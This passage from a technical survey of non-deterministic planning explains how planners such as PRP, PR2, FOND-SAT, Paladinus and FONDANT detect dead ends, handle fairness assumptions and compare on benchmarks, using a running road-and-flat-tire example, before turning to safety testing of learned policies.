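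### Regression and forbidden pairs

PRP next determines which actions could produce the situation it has just described. It uses regression, which takes a partial description p of a state, an action a and one of its outcomes o, and computes what must be true beforehand for a to lead to p through o. For each variable v:

R(p, a, o)(v) = Preₐ(v), if a requires a value for v

R(p, a, o)(v) = ⊥, if a requires none and p(v) = o(v)

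R(p, a, o)(v) = p(v), otherwise

Here Preₐ(v) is the value that a requires, and ⊥ means that there is no condition on v. The second line covers conditions that the outcome itself brings about, which need not be true before. Regression applies only if p and o are consistent, meaning that they don't give any variable two different values. For a dead end d, the planner then forbids

{ ⟨R(d, a, o), a⟩ : o is an outcome of a, and o is consistent with d }

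Each member is a forbidden state-action pair. A pair is forbidden if even one of the action's outcomes leads to the dead end.

Let d be "at M with a flat tire". Driving from A to M requires the car to be at A with sound tires, and its outcomes are "at M with sound tires" and "at M with a flat tire". Only the second is consistent with d. Because the action requires values for both variables, regressing d through that outcome gives "at A with sound tires", and PRP forbids to-M there. Driving from X to M gives a second forbidden state-action pair in the same way.

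If M sometimes had a spare, the dead end would be "at M with a flat tire and no spare at M". Driving does not move spares, so the third line of the formula keeps "no spare at M" as a condition. The pair would then forbid driving to M only when M has no spare.

The consistency requirement in both papers is slightly too weak. Suppose a driver at M may load luggage only if the tires are sound. Loading changes only the luggage, so its outcome does not mention the tires and is consistent with d. The formula would forbid loading luggage at M with sound tires, even though the tires stay sound. To prevent this, the action's preconditions must also agree with d on every variable that the outcome leaves unchanged. The completeness argument below relies on this stricter version.

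### How PRP finds X

PRP cannot recognize X from the determinization alone, but it can after learning about M-flat. The table shows PRP's steps on the road example, assuming the classical planner tries the riskier routes first.

| Pass | What the planner does | What it discovers | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plans to-M, to-G from A | no plan from M-flat | to-M at A and at X |
| 2 | tries to-X from A, then plans to-B, to-G | no permitted action at X | to-X at A |
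| 3 | plans to-B, to-G from A and fit-spare, to-G from B-flat | no new dead ends | nothing |

A further pass changes nothing, and PRP returns the policy. Its forbidden pairs now include both option-destroying actions at A.

Generalization works less well for X than for M-flat. As published, PRP drops a variable only if the delete relaxation of the determinization confirms that the rest is still a dead end. Like every classical test, this one can't identify X as a dead end. If the model includes the radio, "X with the radio on" and "X with the radio off" therefore remain separate dead ends, and the corresponding pairs for to-X at A each include the radio's state. With ten irrelevant facts that change at random, PRP could have 1,024 versions of X to discover.

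### Why PRP is complete

PRP finds a strong cyclic plan whenever one exists, even though it does not find all dead ends. Suppose that none of the dead ends recorded so far has a strong cyclic plan. Then no strong cyclic plan can use an action that may lead to one of them, so forbidding these actions loses no such plan. Now suppose the classical planner finds no plan from some state using only permitted actions. A strong cyclic plan from that state would contain a weak plan made up of permitted actions, so the state has no strong cyclic plan and is correctly recorded as a dead end. The first recorded dead ends have no weak plan at all, so by induction no recorded dead end, including X, has a strong cyclic plan.

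The proof sketch in the PR2 paper is written only for states where the planner has forbidden every applicable action, but the argument also applies to a version of X where the driver can wait, because waiting alone never leads to the goal.

There are finitely many partial states and actions, so PRP eventually stops discovering new pairs. In its last pass, it finds a plan from every state it examines, and it examines every outcome of every action in the policy, so the policy is a strong cyclic plan. If the classical planner fails at the initial state, no strong cyclic plan exists. MBP's elimination procedure relies on the same reasoning, but PRP applies it only to states that its search reaches.

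An agent can therefore rely on a policy that PRP has confirmed, but the list of forbidden pairs can omit actions that may lead to a dead end. If PRP had tried the route via B first, the list would be empty.

PRP also returns a policy when it finds no strong cyclic plan, either because none exists or because time has run out. It simulates its candidate policies and keeps the one that reaches the goal most often. On a problem named River, this policy succeeded in two thirds of 30 runs. Such a policy can still lead into a dead end, so users have to check whether PRP has returned a strong cyclic plan.

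PRP can also plan during execution, without preparing a policy first. In that mode it only adds to its policy, and Muise and colleagues explain that it must ignore forbidden pairs. The agent learns of a dead end by entering it. This approach failed consistently in Forest, where dead ends are common.

PRP did much better than FIP when planning in advance, settling 378 of 415 problems against FIP's 289, with 30 minutes and 2 GB per problem. These totals include proofs that no strong cyclic plan exists, 73 by PRP and 36 by FIP. The available version of FIP also reported strong cyclic plans for eleven Forest problems that have none. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because an agent would follow such a plan believing that the goal was guaranteed.

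### Misleading plans

PRP's classical planner still ignores an action's risk until PRP finds a dead end that the action can lead to. *Compact Policies*, a 2018 paper by Tomas and Hector Geffner, argues that this can make the search hopelessly long. A weak plan is "misleading" if it is shorter than the shortest run to the goal under any strong cyclic plan. A planner is likely to find such a plan early, although it cannot be part of a solution. The road example has no misleading plans, because the safe route via B needs only two steps. If the road from B to G had five stages, the routes via M and via X would both be misleading.

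Two misleading plans cause little trouble, but some problems have exponentially many. In Islands, the safe alternative to swimming is a longer route over a bridge that animals may block. In a misleading plan, the agent can move some animals out of the way and then swim anyway. With ten animals, there are about a thousand combinations it could move. In Miner, a similar domain, the nearest place to dig is unsafe. In two new versions of Tireworld, a planner can move spare tires around needlessly before taking the dangerous road.

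Geffner and Geffner acknowledge that PRP does not have to reject such plans one at a time, because a single generalized dead end can rule out many of them. They consider this ability limited, and their results support that view. With an hour per problem, PRP solved 26% of the smaller Miner problems, 6% of the larger ones, and none of the Tireworld-spiky problems.

Their own planner, FOND-SAT, considers all outcomes together. It describes the policy as a controller, a small graph in which each node has one action and an arrow to another node for every outcome. It uses logical formulas to require that each action's conditions hold at its node and that every node reachable from the start has a path to the goal node. A SAT solver, a program that tries to find values that make such formulas true, then searches for a controller of a given size. If there is none, FOND-SAT allows one more node and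 tries again.

For the road example, the controller needs four nodes: one each for A, B-ok, B-flat and the goal. A controller that used to-M would also need a node for M-flat, but the solver could not assign any action to that node. The solver therefore rules out both to-M and to-X without having to classify M-flat or X as dead ends.

FOND-SAT solved every Miner problem and 90% of those in Tireworld-spiky. But its formulas grow with the square of the number of nodes in the controller, and it had difficulty when that number exceeded 30. In Triangle-tireworld, where the safe route follows two sides of a triangle, it solved none of the larger problems, while PRP solved them all. It is also not suited to proving that no plan exists, since it would have to try controllers with more nodes than the problem has states.

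*Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) presents Paladinus, a planner that adds an action to its policy only after finding a way to handle all the action's outcomes within a depth limit. It raises the limit after each failure. At B-flat, fit-spare may leave the car at B-flat, and the search does not at first count this loop as handled. Once it finds that the other outcome, B-ok, leads to the goal, it returns to the loop and accepts it, since the driver can try again.

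Paladinus rejects an action immediately if its heuristic gives an infinite estimate for any outcome. This rules out to-M at both A and X. The search at X then fails because no action is left, so to-X fails too. A version with pruning records unpromising states but clears the record when it raises the depth limit, because a state may have failed only because the limit was too low. With five minutes per problem, the best version of Paladinus solved 422 of 590 problems, compared with 412 for PRP and 276 for FOND-SAT.

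### What PR2 changes

Like PRP, PR2 calls a classical planner repeatedly and uses forbidden pairs. It stores its policy as a controller similar to FOND-SAT's and also records the complete states it has explored. Once PR2 establishes that a controller node always leads to nodes that can still reach the goal, it stops exploring the states that this node covers.

Three further changes concern dead ends. Muise and colleagues say that PR2 "poisons" part of its search when it stops working there for the rest of the pass. Suppose PR2 has chosen to-M at A and finds no plan from M-flat. It then poisons the search node for A and everything below it. This includes M-ok, which is safe, but planning from it would be wasted effort because the next pass will not use to-M at A.

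The second change is to the heuristic that guides the classical planner. PR2 starts with a widely used estimate based on a plan for the delete-relaxed problem, then adds a penalty for each forbidden pair that might apply to an action in the calculation. A pair might apply if each of its conditions can become true in the relaxed problem, even if they can't all be true at once.

Suppose again that B is five stages from G, and that PR2 has already forbidden to-M at X. Without a penalty, X appears to be two steps from the goal and B-ok five, so the search goes to X first. With a penalty of 10, the estimate for X rises to 12, and the search tries B first. PR2 penalizes the suspect actions instead of leaving them out of the estimate because an action that looks forbidden in the relaxed problem may be permitted by the time the plan needs it. Leaving it out could make a solvable state look like a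 dead end, whereas the penalty can only make the search explore that state later.

The third change is that PR2 checks each new weak plan before adding it to the policy. It lists every other state that the plan's actions might lead to and tests whether any is a dead end. If the plan from A is to-M, to-G, PR2 finds M-flat, forbids to-M and asks for another plan without first building a policy around the bad one.

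This check recognizes M-flat but not X. At the junction Y from the discussion of MBP, the only action leads either to G or to X. A weak plan from Y goes straight to G, and the check examines X as the other outcome. X also has a weak plan, so it passes unless PR2 has already forbidden to-M there. PR2 discovers the problem only when it tries to plan from X and the check on that second plan finds M-flat. This still happens before execution, but it takes extra search.

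PR2 also tries smaller versions of the problem first, removing objects that appear interchangeable, such as surplus tires. This removes some actions and leaves the rest unchanged, so any plan for the smaller problem also solves the original. If PR2 fails on the smaller problem, the original may still be solvable because the removed tires may be necessary, so PR2 adds objects back.

### The 2024 evaluation

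Muise and colleagues compared PR2 with four other planners on 800 problems from 18 domains, allowing 60 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. Because the domains contain between 8 and 190 problems, they scored each planner by adding up the share of problems it solved in each domain, so a perfect score is 18. The table gives the total scores and the results for seven of the domains. MyND, the oldest of the other four planners, uses heuristic search to extend partial policies.

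| Domain | PR2 | PRP | Paladinus | MyND | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Triangle-tireworld | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Doors | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Islands | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Miner | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Tireworld-spiky | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Tireworld-truck | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
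| All 18 domains | 17.75 | 13.65 | 11.34 | 10.33 | 8.23 |

PR2 solved about 784 of the 800 problems and PRP about 636. PRP solved five that PR2 did not, one in Blocksworld and four in Forest. According to the paper's abstract, PR2 "decisively outperforms" its rivals in 17 of 18 domains, but this overstates its lead in coverage. PR2 solved more problems than every rival in only three domains (Forest, Tireworld-spiky and Tireworld-truck) and tied with the best rival in 14 others. It has the advantage overall because the best rival changes from one domain to the next, and each rival does badly in at least one.

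In Doors, PRP also wrongly reported that the three simplest problems had no solution, which Muise and colleagues attribute to a bug. In effect, PRP treated a solvable initial state as a dead end, despite the proof that its method never does so. Solving all three problems would have raised PRP's total by 0.2.

Muise and colleagues removed the ten problems they found to be unsolvable from their evaluation, seven in First-responders and three in Tireworld, so the results give little evidence of how well the planners recognize such problems. They report that PR2 answered all ten correctly and that some of the other planners failed in unpredictable ways, but ten problems are too few to show how often a planner makes such mistakes.

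To find out which techniques mattered, they switched them off one at a time.

| Technique switched off | Loss in total coverage | Domains with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for forbidden pairs | 2.839 | Miner, Triangle-tireworld, Tireworld-truck, Islands |
| Check of a weak plan's outcomes | 1.570 | Triangle-tireworld, Tireworld-truck |
| Full marking of safe controller nodes | 0.757 | Tireworld-truck |
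| Poisoning | 0.743 | Tireworld-truck |
| Removing redundant objects | 0.743 | Tireworld-truck |

In the other 14 domains, none of the five changed the number of problems solved. PR2 still outperformed PRP without the penalty, the most important of the five. Poisoning and the removal of objects helped only in Tireworld-truck, so there is no evidence yet that they help more generally.

### How far PR2 answers the objection

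Geffner and Geffner designed Islands, Miner and the two Tireworld variants to contain many misleading plans, and PR2 solved every problem in all four. The penalty seems to be the main reason for its success in Islands and Miner. Without it, coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.06 in Miner and to 0.52 in Islands, where PRP's coverage was also 0.52.

In Islands, a planner can easily learn that swimming may be fatal and forbid it wherever the animals are. But if the heuristic still rates swimming as the shortest way across, the search may keep returning to the shore with the animals in new positions. The penalty makes the bridge look better. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, steering the search away from dead ends was harder than recognizing them.

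The gain on Tireworld-spiky is harder to explain. PRP solved 9% of the problems, while PR2 solved them all, whichever technique Muise and colleagues switched off. Several of the techniques may each be enough alone, or the gain may come from something they did not test separately, such as the controller.

PR2 therefore handles the known examples of the objection, but it has no general defence against it. The penalty depends on forbidden pairs already discovered, so it can't help with dangers the search hasn't yet encountered. If many dead ends resemble X, each with irrelevant details that the planner can't remove, PR2 may still have to discover them one by one. The domains that expose this weakness had also been public since 2018, well before PR2 appeared. Muise and colleagues themselves call for new and harder benchmarks, but when *FONDANT* compared strong planners in 2026, it reused 222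 existing benchmark problems.

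## FONDANT: planning without assuming that retries succeed

PRP and PR2 accept plans that keep retrying an action because they assume fairness. Without this assumption, fit-spare can fail forever in the road example, and A no longer has a guaranteed plan. FONDANT, a planner that Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin presented in September 2026, does not assume fairness. It looks for a strong plan and, if there is none, returns a policy that still tries to reach the goal.

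### When to trust a retry

The main argument for fairness is that if outcomes are random, an action with a fixed probability of success will eventually work if it is retried. The planner doesn't need that probability, which is often unknown or hard to estimate. As Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin explain in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, whether a policy succeeds with probability 1 depends only on which outcomes are possible.

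But retries can fail forever even if every attempt has some chance of success. For example, the wheel nuts might wear down so that the first attempt works with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16, and so on. The probability that every attempt fails is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

A model that leaves out a relevant fact can cause the same problem. If a nut has rusted solid, no attempt to loosen it will work. But if the model doesn't include rust, B-flat is the same state whether or not the nut can turn, and a planner that assumes fairness will let the driver keep trying.

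Other outcomes depend on someone else's decisions. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, describe a robot that builds an arch from blocks in a workspace shared with a human, who may move blocks after each robot action. The human can take the arch apart every time, so the robot has no strong plan. A planner that assumes fairness relies on the human eventually leaving the arch alone, but someone determined to stop the robot would never do so.

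A planner that rejects fairness avoids all three mistakes, but it must assume that an action can keep failing no matter how often it is retried. This is too pessimistic for ordinary bad luck such as a flat tire, where most drivers would be right to try again.

### Fairness as a property of runs and as chance

Fairness as defined above is a condition on single infinite runs and doesn't involve probability. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin call it state-action fairness and compare it with stochastic fairness, under which outcomes are random and a policy is a solution if it succeeds with probability 1. They prove that the same policies are solutions under both definitions when the goal is only to reach certain states, at least for policies with finite memory. The choice of definition therefore doesn't affect the road example, PRP or PR2.

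The difference between fair and random outcomes does matter for goals about the course of events. In one counterexample, an agent moves among three positions in a row, left, middle and right. From either end it always moves to the middle, and from the middle it may move to either end. The goal is to be at the left end and to be there again two moves later. If the agent repeats the cycle left, middle, right, middle forever, it makes both moves from the middle infinitely often, so the run is fair, but it never achieves the goal. If the moves are random, such a run has probability zero. With equal odds, the agent misses the goal on ten successive visits to the left end only about once in a thousand times.

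State-action fairness ensures only that each single step keeps occurring, whereas stochastic fairness ensures that every finite sequence of steps that remains possible eventually occurs. The starting position is therefore a dead end under state-action fairness but solvable under stochastic fairness. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin found that three papers published between 2013 and 2019, including one by De Giacomo and Rubin, had confused the two. The papers' algorithms were meant for state-action fairness but were correct only for stochastic fairness, so they could report a solution where none existed.

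### Fairness for some actions only

A planner doesn't have to accept or reject fairness for every action. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* introduced Dual FOND planning, in which the modeller labels each nondeterministic action as fair or adversarial. Rodriguez and colleagues restate its solutions through a rule that marks states as terminating, starting from the goal:

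- A goal state terminates.
- A state where the policy takes a fair action terminates if at least one outcome does.
- A state where the policy takes an adversarial action terminates if all its outcomes do.

The policy is a solution if every state it can reach terminates. For the route via B, only the label of fit-spare matters. If fit-spare is fair, B-flat terminates because B-ok does. A then terminates even if to-B is adversarial, because both states to-B can lead to terminate. If fit-spare is adversarial, B-flat counts as terminating only if it already does, so it never does. The route via M is unacceptable even if to-M is fair, because the policy can reach M-flat, where no action is available.

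Rodriguez and colleagues go further with FOND+, which allows an action to be fair under a condition. An assumption A/B means that the actions in the set A are fair on any run where the actions in the set B occur only finitely often. For example, if A contains lifting a block off a pile and B contains putting one back, a robot that keeps lifting blocks must eventually clear the pile unless it also keeps putting blocks back. The assumption holds because a finite pile can shrink only so many times. Strong planning is FOND+ with no fairness assumptions, and strong cyclic planning is FOND+ with every nondeterministic action in A and nothing in B.

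To show how much the assumptions matter, Rodriguez and colleagues take one small problem with a single policy. Action a leads to one of two states, and from either of them action b leads back to the start or to the goal. They try eight sets of assumptions, and the policy is a solution under only the three that make b fair unconditionally. If b is assumed to be fair only when a occurs finitely often, the policy isn't a solution, because looping forever also repeats a forever.

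The planner FOND-ASP lists all reachable states and has difficulty with more than about a thousand, so it solved only a tiny fraction of the standard FOND benchmarks. On problems that mix fair and adversarial actions, its only competitor was Strix, a general tool for goals in temporal logic. The largest solvable one that FOND-ASP handled had 512 states, compared with 128 for Strix.

Mixing fair and unfair actions suits the road example well, but the modeller must know which failures can be overcome by retrying. If someone labels fit-spare as fair when a rusted nut makes it fail every time, the planner will guarantee that its plan reaches the destination, even though the plan will retry forever.

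### Best-effort policies

FONDANT needs no such labels. To decide what an agent should do when it has no strong plan, it compares policies across all the ways the outcomes might fall. An environment, in this sense, is a complete rule for the outcomes: for every history of states and actions, it fixes what the latest action leads to. A policy and an environment together produce exactly one run. The definitions in *FONDANT* are then:

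- Policy P dominates policy Q if P reaches the goal in every environment where Q does.
- P strictly dominates Q if, in addition, P reaches the goal in some environment where Q does not.
- A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it.

Best-effort planning rules out a policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Best-effort policies always exist, and if there is a strong plan, they are exactly the strong plans. One way to build a best-effort policy is to follow a strong plan from states that have one and a weak plan from states that have only a weak plan. From the remaining states the goal is unreachable, so the policy can do anything.

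*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that if the environment's cooperation makes the goal enforceable, such a policy goes on to enforce it. For example, if the human leaves the robot's blocks in a position from which nobody can prevent the arch from being completed, the robot completes it.

At A, the driver has no strong plan and must choose among three routes. Each later state offers at most one action, so there are three policies to compare.

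| Environment | to-B first | to-M first | to-X first |
|---|---|---|---|
| to-B leads to B-ok; to-M always leads to M-flat | reaches G | stuck at M-flat | stuck at M-flat |
| to-B leads to B-flat and fit-spare always fails; to-M leads to M-ok from A and to M-flat from X | stays at B-flat | reaches G | stuck at M-flat |
| to-B leads to B-flat and fit-spare always fails; to-M leads to M-flat from A and to M-ok from X | stays at B-flat | stuck at M-flat | reaches G |

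Each policy reaches G in an environment where the other two fail, so none dominates another and all three are best-effort. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) calls a strategy dominant if it dominates every other strategy. No policy is dominant at A, and a best-effort driver may take to-M and risk ending at M-flat.

A strong cyclic planner forbids both to-M and to-X at A. The difference comes entirely from the environments in which fit-spare fails forever. The route via B reaches G in all other environments, and would strictly dominate the other two routes if those in which fit-spare fails forever were excluded.

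An equivalent test from De Giacomo and colleagues shows where the definition fails to account for the danger. The test gives a policy one of three values at each point in a run. The policy is winning if it reaches the goal in every environment that fits the run so far, losing if it does so in none, and pending otherwise. A policy is best-effort if and only if its value at every point is the highest that any policy could have there. At A, all three policies are pending, and no policy could be winning. If to-M then leads to M-flat, the policy's value drops to losing, but no policy could do better there, so it still passes the test.

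The test rejects an action that gives up a strong plan. It also rejects one that is certain to make the goal unreachable when another action would keep it possible to reach. Between these extremes, it doesn't distinguish an action that can be retried from one that may make the goal permanently unreachable, so best-effort planning doesn't protect against the latter.

A planner could avoid this weakness by adding a middle step that FONDANT lacks. It would follow a strong plan where one exists, otherwise a strong cyclic plan where one exists, and otherwise a weak plan. The resulting policy is still best-effort by De Giacomo and colleagues' test, because a strong cyclic plan is pending, the highest value possible from a state without a strong plan. At A, this policy would choose to-B. It would guarantee nothing if fit-spare failed forever, but it would not risk M-flat.

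### Minimal states

FONDANT has to find all states with a strong plan and, if the initial state isn't among them, all states with a weak plan. MBP computes the same two sets with decision diagrams. FONDANT instead relies on a property of the models it accepts, which is that a plan that works from one state also works from any state where additional facts are true.

It treats a state as the set of facts that are true in it. In the road example, let the facts be the car's location and "sound", which means no tire is flat. B-ok is then {at-B, sound} and B-flat is {at-B}. Every drive requires "sound". Driving from A to B adds at-B and removes at-A, and if a tire goes flat, it also removes "sound". Fit-spare requires at-B and adds "sound" if it works.

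Suppose a state s has a strong plan and another state t contains all the facts of s and perhaps more. Every action applicable in s is also applicable in t. Each outcome adds and removes the same facts in both states, so the result from t still contains all the facts of the result from s. The agent can therefore reach the goal from t by following the plan for s. The same argument works for weak plans.

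Storing only the minimal states of either region is therefore enough to describe it. A state is minimal if no fact can be removed from it without leaving the region. The minimal states form an antichain, a set of states in which none contains another. With forty irrelevant facts, such as whether the radio is on, the strong region has trillions of states but only three minimal ones: {at-G}, {at-B, sound} and {at-M, sound}.

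The planner starts with the goal facts and works backward. For an action with K outcomes, it picks a stored state bₖ for each outcome k and forms a new candidate:

x = (the facts the action requires) ∪ (b₁ without the facts outcome 1 adds) ∪ … ∪ (b_K without the facts outcome K adds)

Each outcome must add at least one fact of its bₖ and remove none. The action then leads from any state that contains x to a state that contains one of the bₖ, whichever outcome occurs. If x contains no stored state, the planner stores x and retires any stored states that contain it. For weak plans, it needs to consider only one outcome at a time.

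On the road example, this gives the following minimal states.

| | Strong region | Weak region |
|---|---|---|
| fit-spare may fail | {at-G}, {at-B, sound}, {at-M, sound} | {at-G}, {at-B}, {at-M, sound}, {at-A, sound}, {at-X, sound} |
| fit-spare always works | {at-G}, {at-B}, {at-M, sound}, {at-A, sound} | the same |

If fit-spare may fail, its second outcome adds nothing, so the action never produces a candidate for the strong region. If fit-spare always works, it produces {at-B}, which replaces {at-B, sound}. Driving from A to B is then safe whichever outcome occurs, so A joins the region.

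FONDANT stores an action with each minimal state, and a rank that records when the state was added. During execution, the agent finds the stored states that match the current one and takes the action with the lowest rank. The planner therefore has to keep the retired states. For example, B-ok matches both {at-B, sound}, stored with to-G, and {at-B}, stored with fit-spare. The first entry is older, so the driver takes to-G. If the planner had discarded that entry, the driver would keep fitting spares to a sound car forever.

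### What the model must look like

The argument holds only if no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false. If an action required "no ice on the road", adding the fact "ice" could make a solvable state unsolvable. A modeller can avoid this by introducing a separate fact, "road clear". FONDANT gets facts of this kind from a standard translation program that creates one fact for each value of a variable. Each outcome must also add and remove the same facts in every state. If a car skidded only when there was ice, adding "ice" could again make a solvable state unsolvable.

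Even in suitable models, the list of minimal states may be very long. In the earlier example of twenty-five vans, if every van must be either loaded or fuelled, there are about 34 million minimal states, while a decision diagram with a good variable order needs only fifty tests. If instead at least one van must be both loaded and fuelled, there are 25 minimal states, one for each van, while a diagram with a bad order needs millions of tests. Best-effort planning is EXPTIME-complete, like strong planning, so neither representation can be small and quick to compute on every problem.

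The planner also discards candidates that contain facts that can never be true together, such as at-A and at-B. It finds some of these pairs with h². Discarding these candidates shortens the list, but the resulting policy may not cover states that the agent could enter only through outside interference.

### Proving that no plan exists

When the planner runs out of candidates and no stored state is contained in the initial state, the problem has no strong plan. The finished list certifies this, and checking it means confirming that the region contains the goal states but not the initial state, and that no action taken outside the region has all its outcomes inside. If these conditions hold, an adversary can keep the agent outside forever. In the road example, A is outside, and each of its three actions can lead to another state outside the region (B-flat, M-flat or X).

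FONDANT then computes the weak region. If the initial state is outside this region too, it is a classical dead end, and the states outside the region meet the same three conditions as Eriksson and colleagues' certificates. Since FONDANT leaves out unreachable states, a checker would also have to verify the pairs of facts FONDANT used to rule them out. The check can be slow for an action with many outcomes because it has to consider every combination of stored states.

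### Results

Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin compared FONDANT with PR2 and FOND-SAT, both run in their strong-planning modes, on 222 existing problems from eight domains. Each planner had 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory per problem. The table covers the 213 problems that have a strong plan. The average times are in seconds and include only problems that both FONDANT and PR2 solved.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by FONDANT | Solved by PR2 | Solved by FOND-SAT | Average time, FONDANT | Average time, PR2 |
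|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 0.19 | 52.3 |
| Miner | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Elevators | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Tireworld | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Tireworld-spiky | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Triangle-tireworld | 40 | 40 | 32 | 2 | 0.80 | 129.6 |
| Islands | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Zenotravel | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 2.32 | 1.05 |
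| Total | 213 | 213 | 204 | 162 | 0.50 | 24.1 |

FONDANT needed at most 12.2 seconds for any problem. Its advantage over PR2 comes from Doors and Triangle-tireworld, and PR2 was faster on average in the other six domains. After 0.2 seconds, PR2 had solved 139 problems and FONDANT 92, largely because FONDANT spends a fixed amount of time on preparation. When Muise and colleagues tested PR2 on strong cyclic planning, it solved every problem in Doors and Triangle-tireworld, so its nine failures here are weak evidence of how it performs when it may rely on retries.

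Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin also enlarged the problems in several domains. In Doors, FONDANT's time stayed at about 0.2 seconds, while PR2's rose to 1,164 seconds. In Miner, PR2 remained faster until the problems became very large.

The other nine of the 222 problems have no strong plan. FONDANT proved this for each in less than four seconds. PR2 ran out of time on four. On the other five, it showed only that no strong plan exists up to a limit on the plan's width, which doesn't rule out a wider one. FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine.

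All nine have a weak plan, so no sound classical test could have rejected them. FONDANT gives the same answer for all nine, but six are dead ends only for an agent that can't rely on retries. These six are Elevators problems, and Geffner and Geffner report that PRP found strong cyclic plans for every problem in that domain. The other three are Tireworld problems, almost certainly the three that Muise and colleagues found to have no strong cyclic plan, and which are therefore dead ends even if fairness is assumed.

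For best-effort planning, FONDANT was compared with BeSyftP, the planner of De Giacomo and colleagues, on the 47 problems published with BeSyftP. FONDANT answered 46 and BeSyftP 34, and they agreed wherever both gave an answer. BeSyftP accepts a wider range of goals, which may account for part of the difference. Of FONDANT's 46 answers, 36 were strong plans and two were proofs that the goal is unreachable. Only the other eight problems had a weak plan but no strong one, which is the case best-effort policies are for. The tests measured how quickly each planner found a policy, but not how often the policies reached the goal or ended in a dead end when run.

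These are the developers' own results, from a preprint and a single computer, and nobody has yet reproduced them independently.

### Removing the failures

Of the 213 strongly solvable problems, 24 have strong plans only because Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin changed them. They report editing Zenotravel, an air-travel domain, to remove the outcomes in which nothing happens, and Tireworld to remove the outcome in which changing a tire fails. Each domain has 15 problems, and the edits raised the number with strong plans from 0 to 15 in Zenotravel and from 3 to 12 in Tireworld. All three planners received the edited versions, so the comparison between them is still fair.

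Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin believe that the 2018 tests of FOND-SAT did the same. The 2018 figures fit this explanation, at least for FOND-SAT. In strong planning, it solved 12 of the 15 Tireworld problems (80%), while the older planners MyND and Gamer each solved three (20%). FOND-SAT may have been run on the edited problems and the other two planners on the originals.

Removing a failure is more optimistic than assuming fairness, because the edited fit-spare works the first time, while a fair one may fail many times before it works. In the road example, the edit gives A a strong plan, but a real driver's first attempt to fit the spare may still fail.

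If a failed attempt changes nothing, the edit does little harm. The agent can repeat the action, so a strong plan for the edited problem is a strong cyclic plan for the original. The edit then amounts to assuming fairness for one kind of failure and treating all other outcomes as adversarial, which is close to what Dual FOND planning does explicitly. But if a failed attempt used up the spare, removing that outcome would hide a dead end, and the planner would treat an action that could strand the driver as safe.

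The need for these edits shows that the strong standard fits badly with tasks in which people routinely try again. In the original Zenotravel, no initial state has a strong plan, so an alarm for losing one is of no use at the start. The same is true at A, where no strong plan begins with to-B, to-M or to-X, although only to-B keeps the car out of states from which it can never reach G.

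## TarjanSafe and iPI: finding the faulty decision in a learned policy

FONDANT and the planners before it build their own policies, so they can reject a dangerous action while they plan. Many agents instead follow a policy that a neural network learned through trial and error. Such a network can choose an action almost instantly, even in problems too large for a planner, but nothing guarantees that its choices are safe. Before relying on it, its users need to find out whether it ever gives up a safe course of action, and at which decision.

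Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, proposed a framework for such tests in 2022. They define a bug as a state from which the policy does worse than some other policy could. Earlier testing methods reported every failure, including failures that no policy could have prevented. Steinmetz and colleagues left open how to find the decision that causes a bug. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, solved this for policies that must stay out of certain states. Their method has three steps:

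1. Search for runs of the policy that end in failure.
2. Test the states on each such run to see whether a safe policy exists from there.
3. Find the decisions that may lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

### Safe states and faults

The user specifies a set of fail states, such as all states in which a car has crashed. A policy is safe from a state s if none of its runs from s enters a fail state. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it, and unsafe otherwise.

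Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, write this as a value of 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. For a policy π and a state s:

V^π(s) = 1, if s is a fail state

V^π(s) = the largest V^π(s′) among the possible outcomes s′ of π(s), otherwise

The best value V*(s) is the smallest value that any policy achieves from s, so s is safe exactly when V*(s) = 0. Loops can give the second line more than one solution. For example, if an action always returns the agent to the same state, both 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. The smallest solution is the correct one, because an agent that loops without entering a fail state has not failed.

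A policy's decision in a safe state is a fault if at least one of its possible outcomes is an unsafe state. This definition matches that of an option-destroying action, with "safe" replacing "has a strong cyclic plan".

In the road example, let M-flat be the only fail state, and let the car stay at G once it arrives. X is unsafe because its only action may lead to M-flat. A is safe because to-B leads to B-ok or B-flat, and the car cannot reach M-flat from either. Suppose a learned policy drives the car from A to X, then to M, then to G.

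| Decision | State before | Possible outcomes | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| to-X at A | safe | X (unsafe) | yes |
| to-M at X | unsafe | M-ok (safe), M-flat (unsafe) | no |
| to-G at M-ok | safe | G (safe) | no |

The tire goes flat on the road from X to M, but the driver made the mistake at A. The driver had no other action to take at X.

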